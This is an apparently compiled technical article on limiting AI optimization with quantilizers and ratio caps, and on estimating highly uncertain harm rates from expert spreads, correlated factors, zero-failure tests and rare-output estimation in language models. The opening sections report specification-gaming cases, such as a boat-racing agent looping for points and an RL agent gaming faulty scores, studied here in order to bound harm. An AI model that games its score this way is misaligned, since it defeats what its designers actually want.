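# Setting safe limits on AI optimization when the base rate of harm is uncertain by orders of magnitude

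## How a harm rate limits optimization

An optimizing system searches among possible actions for ones that score well on some measure of success. One way to bound the harm it can do is to limit how far its choices may depart from a *reference distribution*, the spread of actions that a human, or an AI model already in use, would take on the same task. People have some experience of how often those actions go wrong, and the limit lets them apply part of that experience to the new system. To set the limit, the operator chooses an acceptable probability of harm per task, and somebody estimates how often actions from the reference distribution cause that harm. Most of the difficulty is in the estimate, which can easily be off by a factor of ten or a hundred for rare and severe harms.

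### Scores that leave harms out

Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so the system optimizes a score that covers only part of it. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects cases from simulation. A learning system in the boat-racing game Coastrunners maximized its score by circling one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Agents evolved under a reward for walking speed grew very long legs and fell over. Simulated swimmers drew free energy from errors in the physics engine. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety theory, describes a more harmful case, in which a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

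The crash is the *harm event*, the specific bad outcome that the operator wants to bound. Its *harm rate*, p, is the probability that one draw from the reference distribution causes it. Suppose that one in ten million plans produced by human traders would cause a crash, and that these plans are more profitable than all the others. A system that picks one human-like plan at random causes a crash with probability 1 in 10 million. A system that draws ten million plans and executes the most profitable one has about a 63% chance of causing a crash, because that is the chance that its pool contains at least one crash-causing plan. Selecting for profit makes a crash likely even though p has not changed.

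In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat this as a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target. In the form they call extremal, a score tracks what people want across ordinary actions, but strong optimization moves the system to extreme actions where the relation no longer holds. This form is worrying because there may be no sign of trouble beforehand, so a good record under weak optimization is poor evidence about strong optimization.

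### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a remedy in posts from 2015 and a workshop paper in 2016. Her *quantilizer* ranks the actions in the reference distribution by score, keeps the top fraction q by probability, and samples one of them in proportion to its original probability. At q = 0.01, for example, it samples from the best-scoring actions that together make up 1% of the reference distribution's probability. At q = 1 it imitates the reference distribution, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches always taking the best-scoring action that distribution could produce.

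Discarding 99% of the probability and rescaling the rest makes each surviving action 100 times as likely as before. In general, if a fraction q of the probability is kept, the factor is 1/q. Carey gives a short proof that no action, harmful or harmless, becomes more than 1/q times as likely. The only case that needs care is the action that straddles the cutoff, which receives whatever probability the others leave over. This is never more than 1/q times its reference probability.

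The harm bound follows for any system with such a *ratio cap*, the largest factor c by which it may raise the probability of any action. Write R(a) for the reference probability of action a, S(a) for its probability under the optimized system, and h(a) for the chance that it causes the harm. Then:

S(a) ≤ c × R(a) for every action a, and therefore

probability of harm = Σ S(a) h(a) ≤ c × Σ R(a) h(a) = c × p.

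The probability of harm is at most c times p. For a quantilizer that is p/q.

An operator can use this result without a list of the harmful actions or a way to recognize one. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe, although the person picking cannot vouch for any particular apple. The bound describes the worst case, in which every harmful action scores well enough to survive the cut. After selection, the probability of harm is still p if harm is unrelated to the score, and below p if harmful actions tend to score badly. The bound is for operators who know too little about the hidden harms to tell which of these cases holds.

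The bound requires that the chance h(a) be the same whichever system takes the action and that the harm follow from a single draw. These conditions are harder to meet with long plans and repeated use, which need separate treatment. The bound rules nothing out when c times p is 1 or more, because every probability satisfies it.

### Why quantilizing is the best guaranteed trade

The same argument covers any hidden harm, whether measured in money, injuries or anything else, as long as the amount is never negative. According to MIRI, drawing from the top 10% of actions causes, on average, at most 10 times as much harm as drawing from the reference distribution, and drawing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

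Taylor also proved that no strategy offers a better guaranteed combination of score and hidden cost than quantilizing when the operator knows only the cost's average under the reference distribution. A cautious operator must then assume that all of the cost could sit on the action whose probability the system has raised by the largest factor. If the system makes that action 50 times as likely as it was under the reference distribution, the expected cost could be 50 times the reference average. The guarantee therefore depends only on the largest ratio. Among all strategies that respect a given cap on this ratio, the one with the highest expected score raises the best actions to the cap and drops the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

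Quantilizing is not worthwhile in every task. Suppose the hidden harm averages 1 point under the reference distribution. Imitation guarantees the average reference score minus 1 point, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees the average score of the top tenth minus 10 points. The quantilizer therefore has the better guarantee only if the top tenth averages more than 9 points above the overall average, which won't happen on a task where good and ordinary actions score about the same.

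The theorem also fails for strategies that take actions the reference distribution would never produce, because past experience puts no limit on the hidden harm of those actions. Carey points out that many methods for mixing imitation with optimization have this fault. A system that maximizes a weighted sum of the two will usually settle on one action, and where the possible actions form a continuum, any single action has reference probability zero.

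Carey then considered other assumptions about what the score omits. If the omitted part can be arbitrarily good but there is a limit to how bad it can be, the best guarantee comes from either pure optimization or pure imitation, never from a quantilizer in between. If it can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, only imitation has any guarantee. This is roughly because a tolerable average may include large harms offset by large benefits, and selection can remove the benefits while keeping the harms.

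These results matter less for a harm rate than they may seem to, because a probability of harm cannot go below zero. No benefit elsewhere can therefore cancel it in the average, and the bound of c times p follows from the ratio cap alone. However, an operator cannot assume that Taylor's optimality result carries over unchanged, because her theorem allows hidden harm of any size, while the harm from a single event of fixed severity is limited.

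### Evidence from simulated tasks

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately faulty score. In Mountain Car, where a car must climb out of a valley to a finish line, the score rewarded movement to the right. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot should travel forward, the score rewarded leaning forward. Video Pinball used the ordinary game score, but Carey counted trapping the ball so that it kept bouncing between two bumpers as misbehavior. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations, an imitator learned from all of them, and a reinforcement learning agent maximized the faulty score directly.

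The reinforcement learning agent gamed the score in all three tasks and did badly by the true measure, and the quantilizers beat it each time. Against plain imitation they did less well. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better than the imitator in Hopper. In the other two tasks the quantilizers were somewhat worse, and one of those was Video Pinball, the only task of the three where Taylor's guarantee applies. (The paper's abstract, which has quantilization outperforming the baselines on these tasks, is more favorable than the results.)

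One likely reason is that the guarantee covers the exact quantilizer distribution, while a trained network only approximates that distribution from examples. Carey had 380 pinball games, and the top 1% is about four games. The experiments support the claim that limited selection avoids the worst gaming, but they have little bearing on harms that occur once in ten million draws, which would almost certainly never appear in samples this small.

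*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) raises a more basic objection. It considers a quantilizer whose reference distribution is a generative model, and argues that the quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. It adds that the quantilizer needs a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. Both points seem right, since the ratio cap applies equally to brilliant actions and disastrous ones, and finding one action in the top fraction q by sampling takes about 1/q draws. But if the reference distribution is much safer than the task requires, its harm rate can rise a thousandfold and still be acceptable. Whether it is that safe depends on how small p is compared with the harm that the operator will accept.

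### From a tolerance to a limit

The *tolerance*, t, is the largest acceptable probability of harm per task. The probability of harm is at most c times p, so the operator can stay within the tolerance by choosing a cap c no larger than t/p.

A convenient measure of the cap is its base-2 logarithm, called *bits of selection*. One bit allows any action to become up to twice as likely, two bits up to four times, and ten bits up to about a thousand times. The measure also applies to best-of-N sampling, a cruder method that developers already use with language models. They draw N answers from the model and keep the one with the highest score. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the N draws, so its probability rises by a factor of at most N, which is the method's ratio cap. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a paper on training language models under safety constraints, reports results with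 N = 10, or at most 3.3 bits. It also notes that drawing more candidates leads toward the best answer when the models that score reward and cost are accurate, but may not when they contain errors.

The bound fits naturally into what researchers call a guaranteed-safe design, which combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The specification could be an upper limit on the probability of harm, as *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes for a British government research program. The tolerance would go in the specification, the harm rate would go in the world model, and the verifier would confirm that the system stays within the ratio cap.

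The calculations from here on use a single example. An operator sets the tolerance at 1 in 1,000 per task. The operator's median estimate of the harm rate is 1 in 10 million, so the true rate is as likely to be above that as below it. The uncertainty has a *log spread*, s, of 1, meaning that the standard deviation of the estimate is one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.

If the operator ignores the spread and treats the median as the truth, the calculation takes one line:

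c = t/p = 0.001 / 0.0000001 = 10,000.

This is 13.3 bits of selection. The system could draw from the top 0.01% of the reference distribution, or take the best of 10,000 samples, and the probability of harm would be at most 1 in 1,000. The table also gives the bound for weaker selection.

| Ratio cap c | Fraction kept by a quantilizer | Bits of selection | Largest probability of harm if p is 1 in 10 million |
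|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 3.3 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 6.6 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 13.3 | 1 in 1,000 |

A cap of 10,000 is generous, allowing a thousand times as much selection as the best-of-10 experiments. It also uses up the whole risk tolerance even if the median estimate of the harm rate is correct. Demski and Garrabrant reach the same rule, dividing the expected error of the reference distribution by the acceptable risk to get the fraction to keep, but they leave open how to estimate the error or choose the risk. They warn that as the operator adjusts this fraction to optimize harder, performance seems to improve while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly all at once.

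The operator in the running case has reason to take that description seriously, because with a log spread of 1, a harm rate a hundred times the median is only two standard deviations above it. At that rate, 1 in 100,000, a cap of 10,000 allows a 1 in 10 probability of harm on every task, rather than 1 in 1,000. The operator must decide how much selection to permit when the harm rate may be that far above the best guess.

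## Writing the harm rate as a distribution over orders of magnitude

To decide how much selection to permit, the operator needs to know how likely each of the higher harm rates is, which requires a probability distribution over the harm rate p. Since p is itself a probability, the calculation has two layers of probability. The harm rate has a fixed but unknown value, and the distribution describes what people believe about it.

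Nuclear engineers have written uncertain rates as probability distributions since the 1970s, because they also need figures for accidents that almost never happen. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a training lecture from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls this the "probability of frequency" model. One example is a failure rate with a median of 4.6 in 100,000 and a 95th percentile of 7.8 in 100,000, which means the analyst is 95% confident that the true rate is below 7.8 in 100,000.

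### Why a plus-or-minus interval fails

People usually attach a symmetrical margin to an estimate, such as 50 kilograms plus or minus 2. This does not work for a harm rate of 1 in 10 million. A probability can't be negative, so the widest possible interval runs from zero to 2 in 10 million. That covers any overestimate, but an underestimate of no more than a factor of two. An operator who suspects that the true rate is ten times the estimate can't express this with a symmetrical margin.

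Estimates of how often rare events happen tend to be off by a multiplicative factor. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1985), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), explains how nuclear engineers express this uncertainty. If the best estimate is one accident in 1,000 years of reactor operation, "plus or minus a factor of 10" means anywhere from one in 100 years to one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the best estimate is −3 and those of the bounds are −2 and −4, so the margin is symmetrical on a log scale. In the running case, the logarithm of the median is −7, and one order of magnitude either way covers −8 to −6.

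A log scale also lets readers compare rates of very different sizes. In industry-wide data that the NRC reports, service water pumps failed twice in 16 million hours, or about once in 8 million hours, while standby pumps failed about once in 9,000 hours during their first hour of operation. On a linear axis long enough to show the standby pump rate, the service water pump rate is indistinguishable from zero.

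A probability curve on a log axis can mislead if its height still measures probability per unit of frequency. The NRC plots the estimated frequency of core damage at the Surry nuclear plant on both linear and log axes, and on the log axis the curves for the smaller frequencies are by far the tallest. They are tall because all their probability falls within a tiny range of frequencies near zero, not because analysts are surer of them. Plotting probability per order of magnitude removes the distortion.

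### The lognormal distribution

If the logarithm of the harm rate follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then the harm rate follows a *lognormal* distribution. Two numbers describe it completely, the median m and the log spread s:

log₁₀ p ~ Normal(log₁₀ m, s²)

*Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Britton, Al Hassan and Ring), a guide for aerospace analysts, recommends the lognormal for failure rates because it covers only positive numbers and has a long tail on the high side. The lognormal also makes sense mathematically, because a rare harm often requires several unlikely things to happen together, so its rate is a product of several probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and a sum of many independent uncertain terms tends toward a normal distribution, so the product tends toward a lognormal.

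This reason does not apply to every harm. Britton and colleagues cite earlier research that found the lognormal appropriate for simple components that fail in only one way. If a harm can happen in several unrelated ways, each needs its own distribution. The operator then adds the rates, and the total is not exactly lognormal.

Risk analysts usually state the width as an *error factor*, the 95th percentile divided by the median. An error factor of 5 means a 5% chance that the true rate is more than five times the median and a 5% chance that it is less than a fifth of it. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the conversions are:

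error factor = 10^(1.645 × s)

s = log₁₀(error factor) / 1.645

mean = m × 10^(1.151 × s²)

(Britton and colleagues use natural logarithms, on which the standard deviation is 2.303 times s. Their formulas give the same results.)

| Error factor | Log spread s | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| 44 | 1 | 14 |
| 1,950 | 2 | 40,000 |

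The same conversion works when someone can give only a range. *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis* (Guarro, 2014) gives 0.01 to 0.10 as a reasonable range for the chance that a typical medium or heavy American launch vehicle fails on a mission. If these are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the median is halfway between them on the log scale, at 0.032. The error factor is then 3.2 and the log spread is 0.3.

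The running case is far more uncertain than that. With a median of 1 in 10 million and a log spread of 1, the 5th percentile is 2.3 in a billion and the 95th is 4.4 in a million. The mean is 1.4 in a million, 14 times the median, because a small chance of much higher rates pulls it up. The true rate still has about an 88% chance of being below the mean. An operator therefore has to choose whether to use the mean or some percentile in the safety bound, which is a separate decision from describing the uncertainty.

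### What a point estimate stands for

Before adding a spread to a single reported figure, the analyst must decide whether that figure is the mean or the median. Aerospace analysts usually treat it as the mean, which Britton and colleagues consider dangerous. In their example, the reported rate is 50 failures per million hours. Raising the error factor from 3 to 9 lowers the median from 40 to 20 if 50 is the mean, but raises the mean from 62 to 122 if 50 is the median. In a hypothetical comparison of two designs, the choice of mean or median changed which design looked safer.

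With larger spreads the effect becomes perverse, because an operator who reports more uncertainty can get a lower upper bound and permission to optimize harder. Suppose the operator in the running case had treated 1 in 10 million as the mean. The 95th percentile would be 3.1 in 10 million at s = 1 but only 4.8 in a billion at s = 2, because keeping the mean fixed while the tail grows shifts nearly all of the distribution downward. Britton and colleagues recommend fixing the median, as the running case does, so that greater uncertainty always raises the upper percentiles.

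### Rates above one

A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so it assigns some probability to harm rates above one, which are impossible because the rate is itself a probability. In the running case this makes no practical difference, since a rate of one is seven standard deviations above the median on the log scale. With the same median and a log spread of 2, a rate of one is only 3.5 standard deviations above the median, and the distribution assigns a probability of about 1 in 4,300 to rates above one.

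Only a small share of the distribution lies above one, but those impossible rates are so large that they dominate the average. The formula gives a mean of 4.0 in 1,000, and about 87% of it comes from rates above one. The simplest fix is to count every rate above one as exactly one, averaging min(1, p) instead of p. The possible rates then contribute 0.54 in 1,000 and the capped ones 0.23, for a mean of about 0.8 in 1,000. If the operator, whose tolerance is 1 in 1,000, judged safety by the mean, the uncorrected figure would rule out even plain imitation of the reference distribution, while the corrected one would barely allow it.

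Simulation software often discards the impossible values instead of capping them. Collier and Reistle (2024), in *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis*, describe the effect at NASA, with a lognormal whose mean is 0.5 and whose error factor is 5. Discarding every sample above one lowers the mean to 0.33, whereas capping would lower it only to 0.41. (They put the share of discarded samples at 24%, but that would be right for a median of 0.5. With a mean of 0.5 it is about 12%.)

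For a harm rate, capping samples at one is more cautious than discarding those above one. A sample above one represents a belief that harm may be nearly certain, and discarding it treats the worst possibility as impossible. Reliability engineers can avoid the problem by putting the lognormal on a failure rate per hour, λ, which can be any positive number. The formula 1 − exp(−λT) then converts λ into a probability of failure within T hours, which never exceeds one.

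Collier and Reistle advise against modeling a probability with any distribution that needs frequent truncation. Even rare truncation matters with a log spread of 2, because the mean depends heavily on the far end of a curve that the analyst chose for convenience. Nobody has a considered opinion about whether the chance that ordinary behavior is almost always disastrous is 1 in 4,000 or 1 in 40,000. Test data can rule out much of the far end, even when the tests show no failures.

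### Multiplying uncertain factors

Analysts often find it easier to break a rare harm into steps and estimate the probability of each one. Suppose a trader's plan causes a crash only if it includes a very large and sudden sale, the market is too thin to absorb the sale, and the exchange's trading halts fail to stop the fall in prices. The median estimates are 1 in 1,000 for the sale, 1 in 100 for a thin market given such a sale, and 1 in 100 for failed halts given the first two. Their product is 1 in 10 million, which is the median in the running case.

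Suppose also that each estimate has a log spread of 0.5, so that its 95th percentile is 6.6 times its median. Because the logarithms add, and the variances of independent quantities add, the spread of the product follows from the sum of the squares:

s² = 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.75, so s = 0.87

The 95th percentile of the product is therefore 10^(1.645 × 0.87), or about 27 times its median, which is 2.7 in a million.

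A common shortcut is to multiply the 95th percentiles of the three factors. This gives 6.6 × 6.6 × 6.6, or about 290 times the median. The result is the 99.8th percentile of the harm rate rather than the 95th, because all three estimates would have to be far too low at once. An operator who used it would set the ratio cap 11 times tighter than the 95th percentile requires. There may be good reasons to be that cautious, but the operator should do so deliberately.

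Some statisticians would defend the shortcut. Guarro discusses an argument by Ferson and Ginzburg that nobody should assign a distribution to a quantity when only its limits are known. If A lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and B lies between 0.3 and 0.5, then on this view we can conclude only that their product lies between 0.06 and 0.20. Treating A and B as uniformly distributed makes the middle values of the product much more likely than its extremes, and the critics regard this as invented knowledge. Guarro replies that the rules of probability link the three quantities, so anyone who assigns distributions to A and B has already taken a position on their product and can't also claim to know nothing about it. He grants that the objection deserves more attention, but notes that the proposed alternative is workable only for fairly simple models.

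Multiplying upper limits has the advantage of needing no assumption about how the errors are related. If an analyst is 95% sure of each of three limits, the chance that at least one is too low is at most 15%, so the analyst can be at least 85% sure that the product of the true values is below the product of the limits.

Analysts who combine factors by simulation can get the mean wrong by drawing too few samples. For a lognormal with an error factor of 5, Collier and Reistle found the simulated mean off by 3% after 1,000 samples and by 1% after 20,000. A lognormal with a standard deviation of 1 in log10 units needs far more samples, because rare high values contribute so much of the mean. The typical error is about 10% after 20,000 samples, and reducing it to 1% takes about 2 million.

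The other error is to calculate the ratio cap, t/p, for each possible harm rate and average the results. The operator should instead settle on a figure for the harm rate first and then divide the tolerance by it. In the running case, the average of the caps would be about 140,000, 14 times the cap at the median, and it would keep rising as the operator became less certain. Collier and Reistle show the same effect when they divide one uncertain probability by another with the same distribution. The ratio averages 2.6, although the ratio of the two means is 1.

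### When factors share an unknown

Adding variances is correct only if the errors in the factors are uncorrelated. They are often correlated because the estimates come from the same analyst, dataset or theory, a problem risk analysts call *state-of-knowledge correlation*. In the trading example, the chances of a thin market and of failed halts may both depend on how other traders behave in a panic. If the analyst has misjudged that behavior, both estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

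Collier and Reistle give the simplest case. A system fails only if two similar parts both fail, and each part has a failure probability with a mean of 0.10 and an error factor of 5. If the two probabilities are separate unknowns, the mean chance that both parts fail is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. If the parts are so alike that they share one unknown probability x, the chance that both fail is x². The mean of x² is the square of the mean of x plus the variance of x, or 0.01 + 0.016 = 0.026.

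Neither part causes the other to fail in this example. The failures are independent given the true value of x, so the whole difference between the joint mean and the naive figure comes from uncertainty about x. That difference grows quickly with the spread. At an error factor of 5, which is a log spread of 0.42, the joint mean is 2.6 times the naive figure. With a log spread of 1 for each part, it would be 200 times the naive figure, provided the probabilities stay well below one.

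Partial overlap falls between these extremes. If r is the correlation between the logarithms of two factors, the variance of the product gains an extra term for each pair:

s² = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + 2(r₁₂s₁s₂ + r₁₃s₁s₃ + r₂₃s₂s₃)

For the three trading factors, each with a log spread of 0.5, the results are:

| Correlation between each pair | Log spread of the product | 95th percentile divided by median | Mean divided by median |
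|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 27 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 103 | 53 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 290 | 390 |

If all the uncertainty in the three factors comes from one shared unknown, multiplying their 95th percentiles gives the 95th percentile of their product. The more independent the errors are, the more this shortcut overestimates it. The mean is even more sensitive to correlation than the 95th percentile, and rises more than fiftyfold between the top and bottom rows. A correlation of 0.17 would bring the combined spread to 1, the value in the running case.

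Few people can judge a correlation between logarithms directly. It is usually easier to identify the unknown that the factors share, such as how traders behave in a panic, and give it its own distribution. The analyst can then estimate the other factors separately for each possible outcome of that unknown.

### How wide expert intervals should be

All of these formulas take the log spread as given, and the people who estimate it tend to make it too small. According to Britton and colleagues, experts who try to give the 5th and 95th percentiles are likely to give values closer to the 25th and 75th, especially for rare events. Their intended 90% interval would contain the true value only about half the time.

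The correction multiplies the stated log spread by 2.4, because the 75th percentile of a normal distribution is 0.674 standard deviations above the middle and the 95th is 1.645. An expert who allows for a factor of ten either way has stated a spread of 0.61 and should have stated about 1.5. If the spread of 1 in the running case came from such an expert, the corrected spread would be 2.4, and the 95th percentile of the harm rate would rise from 4.4 in a million to about 1 in 1,000, which uses up the tolerance even without selection. Britton and colleagues offer this as a rule of thumb from practice and do not report data for it, so the factor of 2.4 is only a rough guide.

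The best-known engineering example is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also called WASH-1400, which was the first large attempt to calculate the probability of nuclear accidents. The NRC later appointed experts to review the study, and according to GAO, they concluded that it had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in its accident probabilities. They blamed inadequate data, incorrect statistical methods, and an inability to quantify several failures with a common cause. They also found that the study had not recognized fires, earthquakes and human actions as important ways accidents can start.

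The reviewers could not tell whether the central estimates were too high or too low, because some of the study's assumptions overstated the risk and others understated it. Their complaint about the width of the intervals holds either way. Common causes also mean that the failures themselves may be correlated, as well as the errors in estimating them.

Engineers used to estimate a rocket's probability of failure from handbook data on its parts, multiplied by factors that allowed for the stress of launch. Guarro reports that, after enough launches, the record showed this method had underestimated the probability, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. Some analysts now start from the record of whole vehicles and work down to the parts. An operator who has estimated a harm rate step by step could likewise check it against whatever is known about the overall rate of comparable accidents.

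Errors like these are partly bias, and widening the interval is a poor way to correct bias. In a fire-safety example from NRC, analysts compared a model of how fast fire spreads along cables with experiments. The measured speed was typically 15 times the prediction, with a 90% range of about 4 to 57 times. The spread around that typical error is modest, at s = 0.36. An analyst who widened the distribution but kept the model's prediction as the median would not fix the main error, a median that is too low by a factor of 15.

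### Measured errors for rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) measured how far estimates of very small probabilities fall from the truth. They fed random text of eight kinds to three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often each model would choose a particular token, or word fragment, as its next output. To establish the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, then selected tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would almost never have produced the chosen token.

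Some methods searched for inputs that trigger the token and then corrected the estimate for that search. Others fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated into its tail. Many of the estimates were exactly zero, which is useless for setting a ratio cap because dividing the tolerance by zero would permit unlimited selection. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true rates.

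After that adjustment, the best method for each model had a typical error of 0.65 to 0.77 orders of magnitude. (This assumes the paper's squared log errors use natural logarithms, as their size implies.) Guessing the same constant for every token gave an error of about 1.1, so the methods removed only about a third of the error. The adjustment also relied on knowing the answers for other tokens, which no operator would have.

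Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and data without that adjustment. Their method starts with 2,000 internal states of the model, keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target token, replaces the rest with altered copies of those it kept, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round, so about 18 rounds are enough to reach a probability of 1 in 10 million. They compared this method with Wu and Hilton's best extrapolation method, which treats two parts of the model's activity as independent and recombines them to create billions of artificial samples.

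Parulekar and Liu ran both methods five times on each of 264 targets. Repeated runs on the same target typically differed by at most 0.10 orders of magnitude. Across different targets, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude for their method and 0.6 to 1.8 for the older one, depending on the model and the kind of text. The 3.1 figure may overstate their method's usual error, because they deliberately included 24 targets on which it had already failed badly. Even so, an operator who took close agreement between runs as a sign of accuracy would be seriously misled.

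The largest errors came from an assumption about the tails of the distribution fitted to the model's internal states. The method needs this distribution before it can alter the copies. Parulekar and Liu tried several distributions on 12 targets for each of three kinds of text. For random hexadecimal strings, a normal distribution made 92% of the estimates at least 1,000 times too low, while one with much heavier tails produced no errors of that size. The choice mattered much less for the other two kinds of text. Since every round uses the same fitted distribution, a mistake in its tail can bias all 18 factors in the same direction, which would be an extreme case of factors sharing an unknown.

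The older method tended to overestimate instead, most of all for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method was generally more accurate when they penalized errors in both directions about equally, but the older one did better when they penalized underestimates more heavily. An operator setting a limit on optimization is closer to the second situation, because an estimate 1,000 times too low permits 1,000 times too much selection, while an overestimate of the same size reduces performance.

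In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the chance that repeated sampling would produce the unwanted behavior for each query in a test set. They then used extreme value statistics to forecast the highest such chance among the far larger number of queries that a deployed model receives. They did not estimate the uncertainty of their forecasts, and they list this as future work along with testing how well the fitted distributions match the tail. An operator who took a harm rate from such a forecast would have to supply the log spread separately.

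The experiments with known answers used small models, random text and single-token outputs, so they don't give a log spread for harms caused by current systems. But the task was easier in important ways, because the researchers could specify the inputs exactly and recognize the event with certainty, and typical errors were still about 0.6 to 3 orders of magnitude. A log spread of 1 is therefore not especially pessimistic for the running case, and an operator who wants to use a smaller one should have evidence for it.

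## Updating the harm rate on tests that show no failures

The most direct evidence about a harm rate comes from sampling the reference distribution. The operator has a human or the existing model carry out n tasks and checks each one for the specified harm. If the harm is rare, the operator will usually find no cases. This result limits how high the harm rate can plausibly be but gives almost no information about how low it is, so the conclusion depends partly on what the operator believed beforehand.

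### The 3/n bound

If the draws are independent, the chance that all n are harmless is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ exp(−n × p)

The chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests, each with probability p of harm, falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. If the harm rate were higher than 3/n, a test run with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound. A million tests without a failure give a bound of 3 in a million. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of safety software that handles 4,602 test demands without failing, which supports 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

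They point out that this calculation assumes that the check catches every failure and that the tests represent real use. An imperfect check is easy to correct for if we know what share of failures it catches. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Unrepresentative tests are harder to correct for.

The 3/n bound needs no prior opinion about the harm rate, but it needs many tests. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, the median in the running case, the operator needs 30 million draws from the reference distribution with no harm. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10 million, there is a 95% chance that at least one draw causes the harm and the test fails. To have a 90% chance of passing, the reference distribution would need a true harm rate about 28 times lower than 1 in 10 million.

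The 95% refers to how often a bad reference distribution would pass the test, not to the probability that the harm rate is below 3/n. To calculate that probability, the operator needs a prior distribution, which describes the operator's beliefs about the harm rate before the tests.

### How a clean record changes the prior

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each possible harm rate p by the chance of a clean record over n tests at that rate, exp(−n × p), and then rescales the results to add up to one. At a tenth of 1/n the multiplier is 0.90, so the tests give little evidence against rates that low. It is 0.37 at 1/n, 0.05 at 3/n and less than 1 in 20,000 at 10/n. A clean record therefore cuts off the distribution over about one order of magnitude around 1/n and leaves its shape below that range nearly unchanged.

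In the running case, where the median is 1 in 10 million and the log spread is 1, numerical integration gives these results, all in harms per million draws:

| Clean draws | 3/n bound | 95th percentile | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 2.2 | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.036 |

The first 100,000 draws, if they show no failures, cut the mean rate by two-thirds, because even a modest test rules out the very high rates that made up most of the mean. This happens even though the operator had already put a 93% probability on seeing no failures. The draws look useless by the 3/n standard because their bound is about seven times higher than the operator's initial 95th percentile.

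Updating on tests that show no failures helps most when the uncertainty is very wide. With a log spread of 2, 10,000 draws with no failures would lower the mean harm rate from about 800 in a million to 3.8 in a million, a factor of about 200.

The low end barely moves. After a million clean draws in the running case, the 5th percentile falls from 2.3 to 1.7 in a billion because of the rescaling. A million draws cannot distinguish a rate of 1 in 100 million from one of 1 in 10 billion, because both would almost certainly produce a clean record.

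### Why a flat prior on the log scale is not cautious

An operator who has no idea of the order of magnitude of the harm rate might try to be impartial by giving every order of magnitude the same probability. This *log-flat* prior needs a lower limit, because probability can't be divided equally among infinitely many orders of magnitude, and the operator can't determine that limit by testing.

Suppose that one operator starts the prior at 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²) and another at 10⁻²⁰, and both extend it up to one. Before any tests both priors look very pessimistic. The first gives a 5% probability to harm rates above 1 in 4, and the second to rates above 1 in 10. Their 95% bounds after a million clean draws are shown here with those from some other priors:

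| Prior | 95% bound after a million clean draws |
|---|---|
| Uniform in p | 3.0 in a million |
| Jeffreys | 1.9 in a million |
| Lognormal from the running case | 0.69 in a million |
| Log-flat from 10⁻¹² | 0.43 in a million |
| Log-flat from 10⁻²⁰ | 0.13 in a million |

The two log-flat bounds are 7 and 23 times lower than the standard one. The million draws removed most of the probability from the top six orders of magnitude in both priors. The remaining probability is spread over about six orders of magnitude in the first prior and 14 in the second, so a much larger share of the second lies at extremely low rates. The second operator would permit more than three times as much selection as the first, only because they disagree about whether rates below 1 in a trillion are possible. Reducing the prior's lower limit further would push the bound toward zero.

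The uniform prior gives the same answer as the 3/n rule because it is extremely pessimistic, with all but one millionth of its probability on rates above 1 in a million. The Jeffreys prior, a standard default that puts somewhat more weight on low rates, gives about 1.9/n. Even the lognormal in the running case gives a bound four times lower than the tests alone support. That may be reasonable if the operator has good grounds for the median of 1 in 10 million, but the extra confidence comes from those grounds, not the tests.

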